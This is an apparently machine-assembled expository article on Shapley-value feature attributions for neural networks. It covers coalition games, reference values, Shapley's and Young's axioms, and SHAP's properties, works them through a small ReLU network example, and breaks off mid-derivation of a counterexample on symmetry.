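# Shapley values as feature attributions for neural networks: what the axioms require and how networks can be built to satisfy them

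## Features, reference values and coalition games

A feature attribution explains one output of a machine-learning model by splitting it into a number for each feature of the input. A feature is any part of the input that receives its own number, such as a column of a table, a pixel or block of pixels, or a word. The Shapley value is the most studied rule for doing this. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced it in 1953 to divide the winnings of a cooperative game among its players, and its appeal rests largely on a theorem that it is the only rule satisfying a certain short list of axioms. Engineers usually train a neural network first and estimate Shapley values for it afterwards. Since 2021, some researchers have instead built networks whose structure or training makes the split part of the prediction.

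### The network and the question

A neural network is a function from a list of numbers to one or more numbers, built from a series of simple steps. A typical step takes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant called the bias, and applies a simple nonlinear function to the result. A common choice is ReLU (rectified linear unit), $\mathrm{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z)$, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero. ReLU has two straight pieces, so a network of weighted sums and ReLUs is piecewise linear. Within any region of inputs where no ReLU's input changes sign, the network is linear.

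A very small network will serve as the running example:

$$f(x) = 2x_1 + 3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1) + x_3$$

It has a single ReLU unit, which gives $x_1$ and $x_2$ a weight of 1 each and has a bias of −1. The output is three times that unit, plus $2x_1$ and $x_3$, which reach the output directly. At the input $x = (1, 1, 0)$ the unit comes to 1 and the output is 2 + 3 + 0 = 5. (In a classifier, $f$ would normally be the logit for one class, the raw score before it becomes a probability.)

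An attribution for this input is a list of three numbers, each giving the amount of the 5 to credit to one feature. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, give the example of a model that makes loan decisions, where the attributions measure how much each feature influenced the decision for one applicant. These attributions describe the model's calculation. Whether the applicant would become a better risk by earning more is a causal question about the world, and Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, warn that people often confuse the two.

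The term $2x_1$ involves only feature 1, so 2 of the 5 units plausibly belong to that feature. The other 3 are harder to assign because the ReLU outputs zero if either $x_1$ or $x_2$ drops to 0 while the other remains at 1. A quantity that appears only when all the features in some set are present together is an interaction, and most of the difficulty of attribution lies in deciding which features to credit for it.

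### Compared with what

A seemingly natural way to explain a linear model's prediction is to credit each feature with its coefficient times its value. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022) point out in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* that this implicitly compares each feature with a value of zero. Their example is a linear model whose inputs are height, weight and gender. If the data code male as 0, a man's gender gets an attribution of zero. If male is recoded as 1 and the model is adjusted so that its predictions stay the same for everyone, the same man's gender gets an attribution of −10.

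An attribution needs a reference value for each feature, often called a baseline, which replaces the feature's value when the feature counts as absent. According to *A Baseline for Shapley Values in MLPs* (2020), the standard choice for neural networks is all zeros, which equals the average input if the features have been standardised. But if a feature is 1 when something is present and 0 when it isn't, this choice gives every 0 an attribution of zero, even though the absence of a symptom may be what changed a diagnosis.

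### Coalitions

Cooperative game theory describes a game by what each group of players can earn together. A group is a coalition, and a function $v$ gives the earnings $v(S)$ of every coalition $S$; game theorists call it the characteristic function, as Serrano explains in *Cooperative Games* (2007). A player's marginal contribution to a coalition is the amount by which its earnings rise when the player joins:

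$$v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)$$

*The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics* (Shapley, 1967) describes a game in which some players own a right glove and others a left one. A pair is worth a dollar and an odd glove nothing. Suppose two players own right gloves and one owns a left glove. They enter a room in random order, and each is paid their marginal contribution on entering. The owner of the left glove earns the dollar unless they enter first. Each owner of a right glove earns it only by entering after the left glove and before the other right glove, which happens in one of the six possible orders. The Shapley values are the average payments, 2/3 of a dollar for the left glove's owner and 1/6 for each of the others. A competitive market would push the price of right gloves to zero, but the Shapley value gives their owners a little for their bargaining position.

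When Shapley values are applied to a network, the features are the players and the output is the earnings. A coalition is a subset of the features that count as present while the rest count as absent. However, most models need a number in every input slot, and the trained network does not determine what the output should be when only features 1 and 3 are present. Someone therefore has to define the game by supplying a value function, a rule that gives the model's output for every coalition.

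### Three ways to make a feature absent

Write $x_S$ for the present features at their actual values. Researchers fill the remaining slots in one of three ways:

- With a fixed reference value $r_i$ for each absent feature, so that $v(S) = f(x_S, r_{\bar S})$, where $\bar S$ is the set of absent features. This takes one run of the network per coalition.
- With values from records picked at random from the data, whatever the present features happen to be, averaging the outputs: $v(S) = \mathbb{E}[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})]$. Most papers call this the marginal approach, some the interventional one.
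- With values from only those records that agree with $x$ on the present features, again averaging: $v(S) = \mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S]$. This is the conditional approach.

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) shows how these three choices are related. Its method, SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), starts from the conditional average. If the features are independent, that average reduces to the marginal one. If the model is also linear, it reduces further to a single run with every absent feature set to its mean, which is a fixed reference value. Real features are rarely independent and networks are not linear, so in practice the choice affects the attributions.

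In the running example, the three ways of handling absent features give different values for the same coalition. Suppose half the records are (0, 0, 0) and half are (1, 1, 0), and take the coalition containing only feature 1. With reference values of zero, its value is $f(1,0,0) = 2$. Under the marginal approach, $x_2$ is 0 half the time and 1 the other half, so the value is the average of 2 and 5, or 3.5. Under the conditional approach, the value is 5, because every record with $x_1 = 1$ also has $x_2 = 1$.

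Each convention has drawbacks. A single reference value can be arbitrary, as the recoded gender column shows. The marginal approach gives the network input combinations that may never occur, such as (1, 0, 0) here. Conditional averages are hard to estimate, and Chen and colleagues note that these averages spread credit over correlated features even if the model doesn't use some of them directly. Researchers still disagree about which convention to prefer. From here on, the running example uses fixed reference values of zero unless the text says otherwise, because they make the arithmetic easy to follow.

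| Features present | Input to the network | Value of the coalition |
|---|---|---|
| none | (0, 0, 0) | 0 + 3·ReLU(−1) + 0 = 0 |
| {1} | (1, 0, 0) | 2 + 3·ReLU(0) + 0 = 2 |
| {2} | (0, 1, 0) | 0 + 3·ReLU(0) + 0 = 0 |
| {1, 2} | (1, 1, 0) | 2 + 3·ReLU(1) + 0 = 5 |

The four other coalitions, which include feature 3, have the same values as the four in the table because $x_3$ is 0 whether the feature is present or absent.

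### The Shapley formula

For a game with $n$ features, the Shapley value of feature $i$ is a weighted average of its marginal contributions to every coalition that lacks it:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

Here $N$ is the set of all features and $|S|$ is the number of features in $S$. The weights look odd until one goes back to the players who enter a room in random order. There are $n!$ possible orders. For the features in $S$ to come in ahead of $i$ and everything else after it, the members of $S$ can arrange themselves in $|S|!$ ways and the latecomers in $(n-|S|-1)!$ ways. The weight is therefore the probability that $i$ finds exactly the coalition $S$ in the room, and the formula says the same thing as

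$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!} \sum_{\pi} \bigl[v(P_i^{\pi} \cup \{i\}) - v(P_i^{\pi})\bigr]$$

where the sum runs over all orderings $\pi$ and $P_i^{\pi}$ is the set of features that come before $i$ in $\pi$.

With three features, the weight is 1/3 for the empty coalition, 1/6 for each coalition of one, and 1/3 for the coalition of two. Feature 1 adds 2 to the empty coalition, 5 to {2}, 2 to {3} and 5 to {2, 3}:

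$$\phi_1 = \tfrac{1}{3}(2) + \tfrac{1}{6}(5) + \tfrac{1}{6}(2) + \tfrac{1}{3}(5) = 3.5$$

Feature 2 adds nothing to the empty coalition or to {3}, and it adds 3 to both {1} and {1, 3}:

$$\phi_2 = \tfrac{1}{3}(0) + \tfrac{1}{6}(3) + \tfrac{1}{6}(0) + \tfrac{1}{3}(3) = 1.5$$

Feature 3 never adds anything, so $\phi_3 = 0$. Averaging over the orderings gives the same answer with less algebra. In three of the six orderings, feature 1 comes before feature 2, so feature 1 adds 2 and feature 2 adds 3. In the other three, feature 2 adds 0 and feature 1 adds 5. The averages are again 3.5 for feature 1 and 1.5 for feature 2. The Shapley value credits feature 1 with the 2 units it produces alone and splits the interaction of 3 equally between the two features.

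The attributions (3.5, 1.5, 0) sum to 5, the output of the network. This match is less automatic than it looks, because here the output with every feature absent happens to be 0. In general the Shapley values sum to the difference between the output and $v(\emptyset)$, the value of the empty coalition, so one has to add that value back as a constant:

$$f(x) = \phi_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{n} \phi_i, \qquad \phi_0 = v(\emptyset)$$

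Lundberg and Lee call this property local accuracy. Their missingness property requires that a feature absent from the input get an attribution of zero. With fixed reference values, this covers any feature that equals its reference value, as feature 3 does. The network's output still depends on $x_3$, which has a coefficient of 1. If its reference value were 0.5, its attribution would be −0.5 and the constant would be 0.5.

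The other value functions divide the same output differently. With the two kinds of record above, the marginal approach gives (1.75, 0.75, 0) and the conditional approach gives (1.25, 1.25, 0), both with a constant of 2.5. The conditional approach gives features 1 and 2 equal attributions because they always move together in these data, although the network has an extra term for $x_1$.

### Why exact values are expensive

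A set of $n$ features has $2^n$ subsets, or coalitions. In a general network no coalition's value follows from the others, so an exact calculation may have to evaluate all of them. The same $2^n$ evaluations can be used for every feature. Sometimes fewer are enough, as in the running example, where feature 3 was at its reference value and only four of the eight evaluations were needed. Twenty features make about a million coalitions, and thirty make about a billion. Marginal values require still more computation, since each coalition then needs one run of the network for every record in the average.

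Sarpong and Commey put the practical limit for exact computation at about 20 features, but some kinds of model can be handled beyond it. *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (2026) lists linear models and decision trees among those with enough structure for an efficient exact method. Otherwise, people estimate the values. The simplest way is to draw orderings of the features at random and average the marginal contributions. This estimate is correct on average, and its variance is inversely proportional to the number of orderings.

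Exact methods for general networks have recently moved slightly past the limit. *Verified SHAP* (Boetius, Bassan and colleagues, 2026) computes guaranteed upper and lower bounds on the network's output for a whole group of coalitions at a time, and splits the group only where the bounds are too far apart. Once the bounds meet, the Shapley values are exact. On a graphics processor with 48 gigabytes of memory, the standard program, which enumerates every coalition, ran out of memory beyond $2^{20}$ coalitions, while the new method finished a table with 25 features in about five minutes. With 27 features it produced tight bounds but no exact answer within its ten-minute limit. It also handled one image of a handwritten digit, cut into 64 blocks of pixels, in 34 seconds, because the output was constant across large groups of coalitions. Whether such groups exist depends on the network and the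 input, and the worst-case running time is still exponential in the number of features.

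## 1953 to 1988: Shapley's axioms and the formula they determine

In 1953 Shapley set out to assign a number to the prospect of playing a game, much as economists do for the prospect of a gamble. The proof that only one formula satisfies the axioms splits a game into its interactions, and splitting it this way also makes the formula much quicker to compute by hand.

### The four axioms

A rule takes any game $v$ on a set of players $N$ and returns a payment $\phi_i(v)$ for each player. Every game here gives the empty coalition a value of zero, so for a network we first subtract the constant $\phi_0$ from every coalition's value. Modern accounts list four axioms.

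Efficiency requires the payments to add up to $v(N)$, the earnings of all the players together. Hart (1990), in *Advances in Value Theory*, notes that paying each player their marginal contribution to the total generally fails to meet this requirement. In the running example, the output is 5, and it falls by 5 if feature 1 is absent and by 3 if feature 2 is absent. A rule that credited each feature with the drop caused by its absence would therefore assign 8 units.

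Symmetry requires that two players receive equal values if they add the same amount to every coalition that contains neither of them. A feature therefore cannot receive a larger value than an equivalent one because of its name or position, such as being in the first column.

Under the null player axiom, a player who adds nothing to any coalition gets zero, so a feature that has no effect on the output gets no credit. The axiom also rules out guaranteeing every player a share of the total, which some people would consider fair.

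Additivity concerns two games, $v$ and $w$, with the same players. In their sum, $v + w$, each coalition earns what it earns in $v$ plus what it earns in $w$. The axiom requires each player's payment in $v + w$ to equal the sum of their payments in $v$ and $w$, so the payment for one game can't depend on what the players earn in the other. Linearity, the version common in machine learning, also requires that multiplying a game by a constant multiplies every payment by that constant. Shapley's proof doesn't need this second condition.

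Shapley's own list was shorter. It consisted of symmetry, additivity and a stronger form of efficiency, according to *Shapley value* in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics. The stronger form requires that if a coalition $T$ contains every player who affects the value, meaning $v(S) = v(S \cap T)$ for every coalition $S$, then the payments to the members of $T$ add up to $v(T)$. This implies the null player axiom. If player $i$ never adds anything, then $N$ and $N$ without $i$ both meet the condition and have the same value. The payments therefore have the same total with or without $i$, so $i$ gets nothing.

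### Cutting a game into interactions

The simplest games are unanimity games. For a non-empty set of players $T$, the unanimity game $u_T$ pays 1 to every coalition that contains all of $T$, and 0 to every other coalition. Any game is a weighted sum of these:

$$v = \sum_{T \subseteq N,\; T \neq \emptyset} I(T)\, u_T$$

To find the weights, start with the single players and work upwards. The weight of a set is its value minus the weights of all the smaller non-empty sets inside it:

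$$I(T) = v(T) - \sum_{L \subsetneq T,\; L \neq \emptyset} I(L)$$

The weight $I(T)$ is the interaction of $T$. At each set there is exactly one number that makes the total come out right, so a game has only one list of weights. In the running example the calculation goes as follows:

- $I(\{1\}) = 2$, while $I(\{2\}) = I(\{3\}) = 0$.
- $I(\{1,2\}) = 5 - 2 - 0 = 3$.
- $I(\{1,3\}) = 2 - 2 - 0 = 0$ and $I(\{2,3\}) = 0$.
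- $I(\{1,2,3\}) = 5 - 2 - 3 = 0$.

So the game is $2u_{\{1\}} + 3u_{\{1,2\}}$. With only two non-zero weights, it is much easier to handle than a table of eight coalitions.

Interactions can be negative, which usually means that players duplicate each other. In Shapley's glove market, the left glove makes a pair with either of the two right gloves, so each of those two sets of owners has an interaction of 1. All three owners together still have only one pair, worth a dollar, so the interaction of the three is 1 − 1 − 1 = −1. This cancels the second pair, which they can't make.

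### Only one rule is left

In a game that consists of a single interaction, $c\,u_T$ for some number $c$, every player outside $T$ is null and gets zero by the null-player axiom. Any two members of $T$ add the same amount to every coalition that contains neither of them, so by symmetry their payments are equal. By efficiency the payments add up to $c$, so each member of $T$ gets $c/|T|$. These three axioms therefore determine every payment in such a game.

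Additivity carries this to every other game. Since $v$ is a sum of games of the form $I(T)\,u_T$, a player's payment in $v$ has to be the sum of their payments in those games:

$$\phi_i(v) = \sum_{T \ni i} \frac{I(T)}{|T|}$$

The Shapley value splits each interaction equally among the players who take part in it. *HarsanyiNet* (Chen, Lou and colleagues, 2023) credits this form of the value to a 1963 paper by the economist John Harsanyi, and many authors call the interactions Harsanyi dividends. In the running example, the equal split gives 2 + 3/2 = 3.5 and 3/2 = 1.5, as before. In the glove market, the left glove's owner gets 1/2 + 1/2 − 1/3 = 2/3 and each right glove's owner gets 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6, the same as the averages over the six orders of entry.

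The argument so far shows that only this rule can satisfy the axioms, but not yet that it does. The payments add up to the sum of all the interactions, which is $v(N)$. When two games are added, their interactions add, and so do the payments. Any interaction that includes player $i$ is computed by adding and subtracting marginal contributions of $i$. A null player's interactions are therefore all zero, and so is its payment. Two symmetric players have matching interactions and therefore equal payments.

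The formula also agrees with the average over random orders of entry. In a unanimity game, only the last member of $T$ to enter adds anything. Each member is last with probability $1/|T|$ in a random order, so the two formulas agree on every unanimity game. Since both are additive, they agree on every game.

Shapley's theorem was about superadditive games, in which two separate coalitions never earn less by joining. A negative multiple of a unanimity game with two or more members isn't superadditive, so we move the negative terms to the other side of the equation. Then $v$ plus some positive multiples of unanimity games equals a sum of other positive multiples, and we can apply additivity to both sides.

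### Dropping one axiom at a time

All four axioms are needed to determine the Shapley value. For each axiom, some other rule satisfies the remaining three but divides the output of the running example differently.

| Axiom dropped | A rule that keeps the other three | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | Shapley value | 3.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| symmetry | marginal contributions in the fixed order 3, 2, 1 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
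| null player | equal split among all features | 5/3 | 5/3 | 5/3 |
| efficiency | what each feature earns alone | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| additivity | equal split among features that are not null | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0 |

Efficiency is the natural axiom for someone dividing a fixed sum. Weber (1988), in *Probabilistic values for games*, points out that it is much less natural when each player privately judges what a game is worth to them, because nothing makes those judgements add up to the total. *Value Theory Without Efficiency* (1979) drops the axiom and studies semivalues, which average a player's marginal contributions with weights that depend only on the size of the coalition. The standalone rule in the table is an extreme case, with all the weight on the empty coalition. The Banzhaf value, the best-known alternative to Shapley's, gives every coalition the same weight. On the running example it matches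 the Shapley value, (3.5, 1.5, 0), because both divide an interaction between two players in half. But the Banzhaf value gives each player only a quarter of an interaction among three players, leaving the last quarter unassigned.

Some evidence suggests that people don't follow the null player axiom when they divide money. In the experiments in *Fairness through the Lens of Cooperative Game Theory* (de Clippel and Rozen, 2020), impartial observers divided money among agents whose groups could earn different amounts. A one-parameter mixture of the equal split and the Shapley value described their choices well. Any such mixture is efficient, symmetric and additive, but it pays something to a player who contributed nothing. If the two were weighted equally in the running example, feature 3 would receive 0.83 of the 5 units. Such generosity makes sense when the player is a person, but not when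 it is an input feature.

The non-additive rule in the table is crude and discontinuous. If feature 3 added a thousandth of a unit to every coalition, it would no longer be null, and its share would jump from 0 to about 1.67. A rule can fail additivity without jumping like this. *The proportional Shapley value and an application* (Béal, Ferrières and colleagues, 2016) defines one that splits each interaction in proportion to what its members earn alone. If two players earn 2 and 1 alone and 6 together, their interaction is 3, and the proportional rule gives them 4 and 2, where the Shapley value gives 3.5 and 2.5. The shares still sum to the total, equal players still get equal shares, and a player who interacts with nobody still gets what they earn alone. Additivity fails because the proportions depend on the game, and adding another game can change them.

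### What remains without symmetry

The fixed order in the table gives all of the interaction to feature 1 because feature 1 comes after feature 2. The order 1, 2, 3 would give the attributions (2, 3, 0). One can also draw the order at random, not necessarily with equal probabilities, and average the marginal contributions. If $p$ is the probability that feature 2 comes before feature 1, the attributions are $(2 + 3p,\; 3 - 3p,\; 0)$. The Shapley value is the case where all orders are equally likely, so $p = 1/2$.

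Weber called rules of this kind random-order values and found axioms that single them out. *Marginalist and efficient values for TU games* (Khmelnitskaya, 1999) describes Weber's list as Shapley's with a monotonicity condition in place of symmetry. Under this condition, no player may receive a negative payment in a game where an extra player never lowers a coalition's earnings. Some such condition is necessary because the remaining axioms also allow other rules. Suppose a rule counts the order 3, 2, 1 twice and then subtracts the payments from the order 1, 2, 3. In the running example that gives (8, −3, 0). The rule is efficient, additive and fair to null players, yet it gives feature 2 a value of −3 even though adding that feature never lowers the output.

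If efficiency is dropped too, a larger family remains, which Weber called probabilistic values. Each player has their own probabilities for which coalition they will join, and receives their expected marginal contribution under those probabilities. Different players' probabilities need not be consistent with one another. With efficiency, they must all come from a single probability distribution over orders of entry, and symmetry then makes the orders equally likely.

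### Young's theorem

The economist H. Peyton Young found that a single axiom, strong monotonicity, could replace two of Shapley's, additivity and the null player axiom. Strong monotonicity requires that if a player's marginal contribution to every coalition is at least as large in one game as in another, the player's payment must be at least as large too. *Axiomatizing the Shapley Value without Linearity* (Young, 1982), the working paper behind a 1985 article, proves that the Shapley value is the only efficient, symmetric and strongly monotonic rule.

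Young built on a weaker condition of Nimrod Megiddo's, which requires that no player receive less when the total grows and every smaller coalition earns the same as before. Megiddo had shown that the nucleolus, a well-known rule that makes the most dissatisfied coalition as content as possible, can violate even this condition.

The proof uses strong monotonicity only in one special case. If a player's marginal contributions are identical in two games, the inequality holds in both directions, so the player's payments must be identical too. In the running example this is enough to find all three payments:

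1. In a game where every coalition earns zero, symmetry and efficiency give every player zero. Feature 3 has the same marginal contributions in the running example as in that game, namely none, so it gets 0.
2. Feature 2 takes part in the interaction of 3 but not in the 2 units that feature 1 produces alone. Remove those 2 units, and the marginal contributions of feature 2 stay as they were.
3. In the smaller game $3u_{\{1,2\}}$, feature 3 again gets nothing and features 1 and 2 are symmetric, so each gets 1.5. Feature 2 must therefore get 1.5 in the original game as well.
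4. Efficiency leaves 5 − 1.5 = 3.5 for feature 1.

The general proof is an induction on the number of interactions. A player who is missing from at least one interaction keeps the same marginal contributions when that interaction is removed, and the result for smaller games gives their payment. Players who belong to every interaction are symmetric, so they share equally whatever efficiency leaves over. (Young's own version is a little longer because it keeps every game in the argument superadditive.)

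Hart describes it as surprising that additivity follows from these axioms. It is less surprising given that the special case already follows from Shapley's axioms. If a player has the same marginal contributions in $v$ and $w$, that player is null in $v - w$ and gets zero there, so by linearity the player's payments in $v$ and $w$ are equal. Young remarks that this condition looks only slightly stronger than the null player axiom. Together with efficiency and symmetry, it determines the Shapley value, which is additive.

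Khmelnitskaya later showed how much of the theorem holds without symmetry. Suppose payments depend only on a player's own marginal contributions, add up to the total, and are zero for null players. Suppose also that a player is never paid less when coalitions containing that player become more valuable and the others stay the same. With three or more players, only the random-order values satisfy all these conditions, and they are additive. The result fails for two players. One counterexample is the rule that always pays player 1 the smaller of that player's two possible marginal contributions and player 2 the larger of that player's two. The payments add up to the total, but they correspond to a different order of entry when the interaction is negative, so the rule isn't additive.

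In machine learning, strong monotonicity is called consistency, and Lundberg and Lee based the uniqueness theorem for SHAP on it. They also said that consistency makes the symmetry axiom redundant, but *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (van Batenburg, 2025) disproves this with a counterexample.

### Is additivity a demand of fairness?

Most people readily accept efficiency and symmetry. Additivity is harder to judge because it looks like an assumption made to complete the proof. It is also open to the objection that people who play two games together can link them, for instance by threatening to leave one unless they get a better deal in the other. Even if each coalition's earnings add up across the two games, the shares the players agree on may not.

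One defence of additivity comes from Shapley's original purpose. Suppose a coin toss will decide which of two games gets played. As Hart puts it, the value before the toss should be the average of the two games' values, which is additivity with averages in place of sums. This assumes that players care only about averages. A cautious player might accept less in the game that pays well in return for more in the other. Roth (1977), in *The Shapley Value as a von Neumann-Morgenstern Utility*, made the assumption precise by showing that the Shapley value equals a player's utility for a game exactly when the player is neutral to ordinary risk and to what he calls strategic risk. The coin toss is an ordinary risk, while strategic risk comes from the other players. A player who is neutral to strategic risk values a place in a unanimity game with $k$ members at exactly $1/k$. On this reading, additivity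 describes a player's attitude to risk and has little to do with fairness.

*Equitable Solutions in Game Representations and the Shapley Value* (Dubey, 2018) defends the Shapley value on grounds of fairness. It describes facilities that each have their own users and a bill, which can be a cost or a benefit and arises as soon as any of those users joins a coalition. Dubey asked high-school students, actors and politicians, among others, how to share the bills, and all of them said to split each one equally among the facility's users. Every game is equivalent to some collection of facilities, and the equal split always gives the Shapley value. The running example is equivalent to a facility worth 5 that only feature 1 uses, another worth 3 that only feature 2 uses, and a third that costs 3 and is used by both. Feature 1's share is therefore 5 − 1.5 = 3.5, and feature 2's is 3 − 1.5 = 1.5.

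Additivity here means that each bill can be settled without looking at the others, which seems reasonable for real bills. It is harder to justify treating a game that did not come from separate bills as if it had. Dubey justifies this with an axiom from Shapley's 1951 working paper, under which the division may depend only on what each coalition earns, not how it earns it.

There are also reasons to see additivity as mostly technical. Neyman (1989), in *Uniqueness of the Shapley Value*, proved that the axioms determine a game's Shapley value even if they are required only for games built by adding and subtracting its subgames. A subgame is the same game with some players left out. In the running example, the subgame with only feature 1 is $2u_{\{1\}}$, and subtracting it from the whole game leaves $3u_{\{1,2\}}$. The uniqueness proof uses only games built this way, so nobody has to compare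 the network with unrelated models.

Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell derived the Shapley values without additivity in 1989. They give each set of players a number, its potential, and require that the players' marginal contributions to the potential add up to what the set earns. If the empty set has potential 0, then {1} has potential 2 and {2} has potential 0. For {1, 2} the potential $P$ must satisfy $(P - 0) + (P - 2) = 5$, so $P$ is 3.5. Feature 1 contributes 3.5 − 0 = 3.5 to the potential and feature 2 contributes 3.5 − 2 = 1.5, which are again the Shapley values.

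Still, by Young's theorem, a rule that is efficient and symmetric but not additive must sometimes change a player's share when none of that player's marginal contributions have changed. In the running example, the equal split among non-null players gives feature 2 a share of 2.5, but only 1.5 if the network loses the term $2x_1$, which doesn't involve feature 2. Under the proportional rule, too, one player's share depends on what another earns alone. Whether a share should change for such reasons is a question of fairness, and it is easier to think about than a condition on the sum of two games. The question also applies to a network, where no one bargains or bears any risk, although [researchers have raised separate objections to linearity](#) for models.

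## 2010 to 2021: the axioms restated for predictive models

Shapley's axioms apply to games, and a trained model defines a game only once someone decides what it outputs when features are absent. Sundararajan and Najmi recount an early approach for linear regression, in which statisticians retrained the regression on every subset of its variables and used Shapley values to divide the goodness of fit among the variables. These values measure how much each variable matters across a whole data set, so explaining a single prediction requires a different game.

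### From data sets to single predictions

Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2010), in *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory*, wanted a method for explaining the predictions of any classifier. The general methods of the time hid one feature at a time and measured how much the prediction changed. This can miss features that matter. For example, "1 OR 1" is 1, and it stays 1 if we hide just one of the values, so these methods assign no importance to either value.

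The solution is to hide every subset of the features. In 2009 the two researchers had done this by retraining the classifier for each subset. Their 2010 method keeps the trained classifier and averages its output over all possible values of the hidden features, treating every combination as equally likely. If $f_c$ is the classifier's score for class $c$, the value of a coalition $S$ is

$$\Delta(S) = \frac{1}{|A_{\bar S}|}\sum_{y \in A_{\bar S}} f_c(x_S, y) \;-\; \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{y \in A} f_c(y)$$

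where $A$ is the set of all possible inputs and $A_{\bar S}$ the set of all combinations of values for the absent features. The second term is the average output when nothing is known, so the empty coalition has a value of zero.

In the OR example, three of the four possible inputs give 1, so the average output is 3/4 when neither feature is known. Knowing that either feature is 1 raises the average to 1. The coalitions {1}, {2} and {1, 2} therefore each have the value 1/4, and the interaction of the two features is 1/4 − 1/4 − 1/4 = −1/4. Splitting the interaction equally leaves each feature with 1/4 − 1/8 = 1/8.

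Štrumbelj and Kononenko defined a feature's contribution without starting from the axioms. They gave each feature an equal share of every interaction it takes part in, reasoning that the interaction would not exist without each of its members. They then proved that these contributions are the Shapley values.

They also made the method practical to compute by sampling. Each draw combines a random order of the features with a random input and measures how the output changes when the feature in question switches to its actual value. In the worst case, about 65,000 draws per feature are needed for 99% of the estimates to fall within 0.01 of the true value, regardless of the number of features. In their tests, a thousand draws were often enough for a reasonably small error. Most explanations took less than a minute on an ordinary laptop, but explaining one prediction on a medical data set with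 279 features could take over an hour.

The explanations describe what a model has learned, whether or not it is true. The contributions were close to zero for a logistic regression that could not learn an exclusive-or rule. When a support vector machine (another kind of classifier) had overfitted random data, the contributions reflected the false patterns it had learned.

### Additive attribution and its three properties

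*An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions*, a 2016 forerunner of SHAP, extended Štrumbelj's method in order to unify it with others. A year later Lundberg and Lee gave a definition that covered six existing methods. They treat an explanation as a model in its own right, simpler than the original. Each of the $M$ features gets a switch $z'_i$, which is 1 if the feature is present and 0 if it is absent. A mapping $h_x$ turns a setting of the switches into an input that the original model can read. The setting that gives back the input itself is called $x'$, so $h_x(x') = x$. An additive feature attribution is then an explanation model of the form

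$$g(z') = \phi_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{M} \phi_i z'_i$$

In the running example, the Shapley values give $g(z') = 3.5z'_1 + 1.5z'_2$. With both switches on, $g$ equals the network's output of 5. With only the first switch on, $g$ gives 3.5, while the network gives 2. Because $g$ has no interaction term, it can't match the network on every coalition.

Lundberg and Lee ask for a match only at the input being explained. Write $f_x(z')$ for $f(h_x(z'))$, which is the value function in other notation, and $z' \setminus i$ for the setting $z'$ with switch $i$ turned off. In this notation, their three properties are:

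- Local accuracy: $f(x) = \phi_0 + \sum_i \phi_i x'_i$.
- Missingness: if $x'_i = 0$, then $\phi_i = 0$.
- Consistency: if the difference $f'_x(z') - f'_x(z' \setminus i)$ for a model $f'$ is at least as large as the same difference for a model $f$, whatever the setting $z'$, then $\phi_i(f', x) \ge \phi_i(f, x)$.

Consistency compares two models at the same input. If the coefficient of the ReLU in the running example rises from 3 to 4, features 1 and 2 each add at least as much to every coalition as before, so consistency requires that neither attribution fall. The Shapley values rise from 3.5 to 4 for feature 1 and from 1.5 to 2 for feature 2.

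Theorem 1 of the 2017 paper states that the Shapley values are the only additive attribution with all three properties. Lundberg and Lee concluded that any method not based on Shapley values violates local accuracy or consistency. They relied on results from game theory, chiefly Young's theorem. The three properties correspond to the older axioms as follows.

| Property of an attribution | Original in game theory | What differs |
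|---|---|---|
| Local accuracy | Efficiency | Adds back the output with all features absent |
| Consistency | Young's strong monotonicity | The two games come from two models |
| Missingness | None, though it resembles the null player axiom | Concerns features that are absent from the input |
| Symmetry | Symmetry | Left out of Theorem 1 as redundant |

Local accuracy also needs a fixed value for $\phi_0$. Otherwise one could set $\phi_0$ to the whole output and give every feature zero, which would satisfy all three properties as printed. Van Batenburg rules this out by adding the condition $\phi_0 = f_x(\emptyset)$.

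### Absent features and null players

Papers use "missingness" for both Lundberg and Lee's property, which concerns absent features, and the null player axiom, which concerns features that never change the output.

A feature can be present and still be a null player. In the running example, with input (0, 0.5, 0) and reference values of zero, the ReLU receives −0.5 and outputs 0, so feature 2 adds nothing to any coalition. The null player axiom therefore requires its attribution to be zero. Missingness doesn't apply, because the feature's value differs from its reference value.

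Missingness follows from the null player axiom whenever switching an absent feature on leaves the model's input unchanged. Lundberg and Lee describe a text classifier that reads word counts. Switching a word on restores its count in the text, and switching it off sets the count to zero. A word that does not occur in the text has a count of zero either way, so it is a null player and its attribution is zero. The same is true of any feature that equals its fixed reference value.

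This reasoning fails with averages. Suppose a model outputs $x^2$ and the data contain −1, 0 and 1 equally often. An input of 0 is average, but the feature's attribution is −2/3, because the model outputs 0 for that input and 2/3 on average. This doesn't violate missingness if the feature counts as present. When all features of the input count as present, $x'$ is a list of ones, so missingness doesn't restrict the attributions.

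Van Batenburg assumes that different settings of the switches always give the model different inputs. Switching on an absent feature can then change the output, so missingness becomes a separate requirement that the feature get zero attribution, which can contradict symmetry. Suppose there are two features, only feature 1 is present in the input, and the output is 0 with both switches off, 1 with either one on, and 2 with both on. Symmetry requires equal attributions, and missingness gives feature 2 zero, so feature 1 must also get zero. But the output to be explained is 1, so no attribution satisfies symmetry, missingness and local accuracy together. Any correct version of the theorem has to apply symmetry only to features that are present.

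### Why symmetry is not redundant

Young's theorem requires symmetry, but Lundberg and Lee argued in a supplement that consistency already implies it. Van Batenburg's counterexample has two features, both present in the input being explained. The model outputs 0 with neither feature, 1 with either one alone, and 3 with both. The features play identical roles, so symmetry requires an attribution of 1.5 for each.

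Now let the features enter in a fixed order, feature 2 before feature 1, and credit each with what it adds:

$$\phi_2 = f_x(\{2\}) - f_x(\emptyset) = 1 - 0 = 1$$

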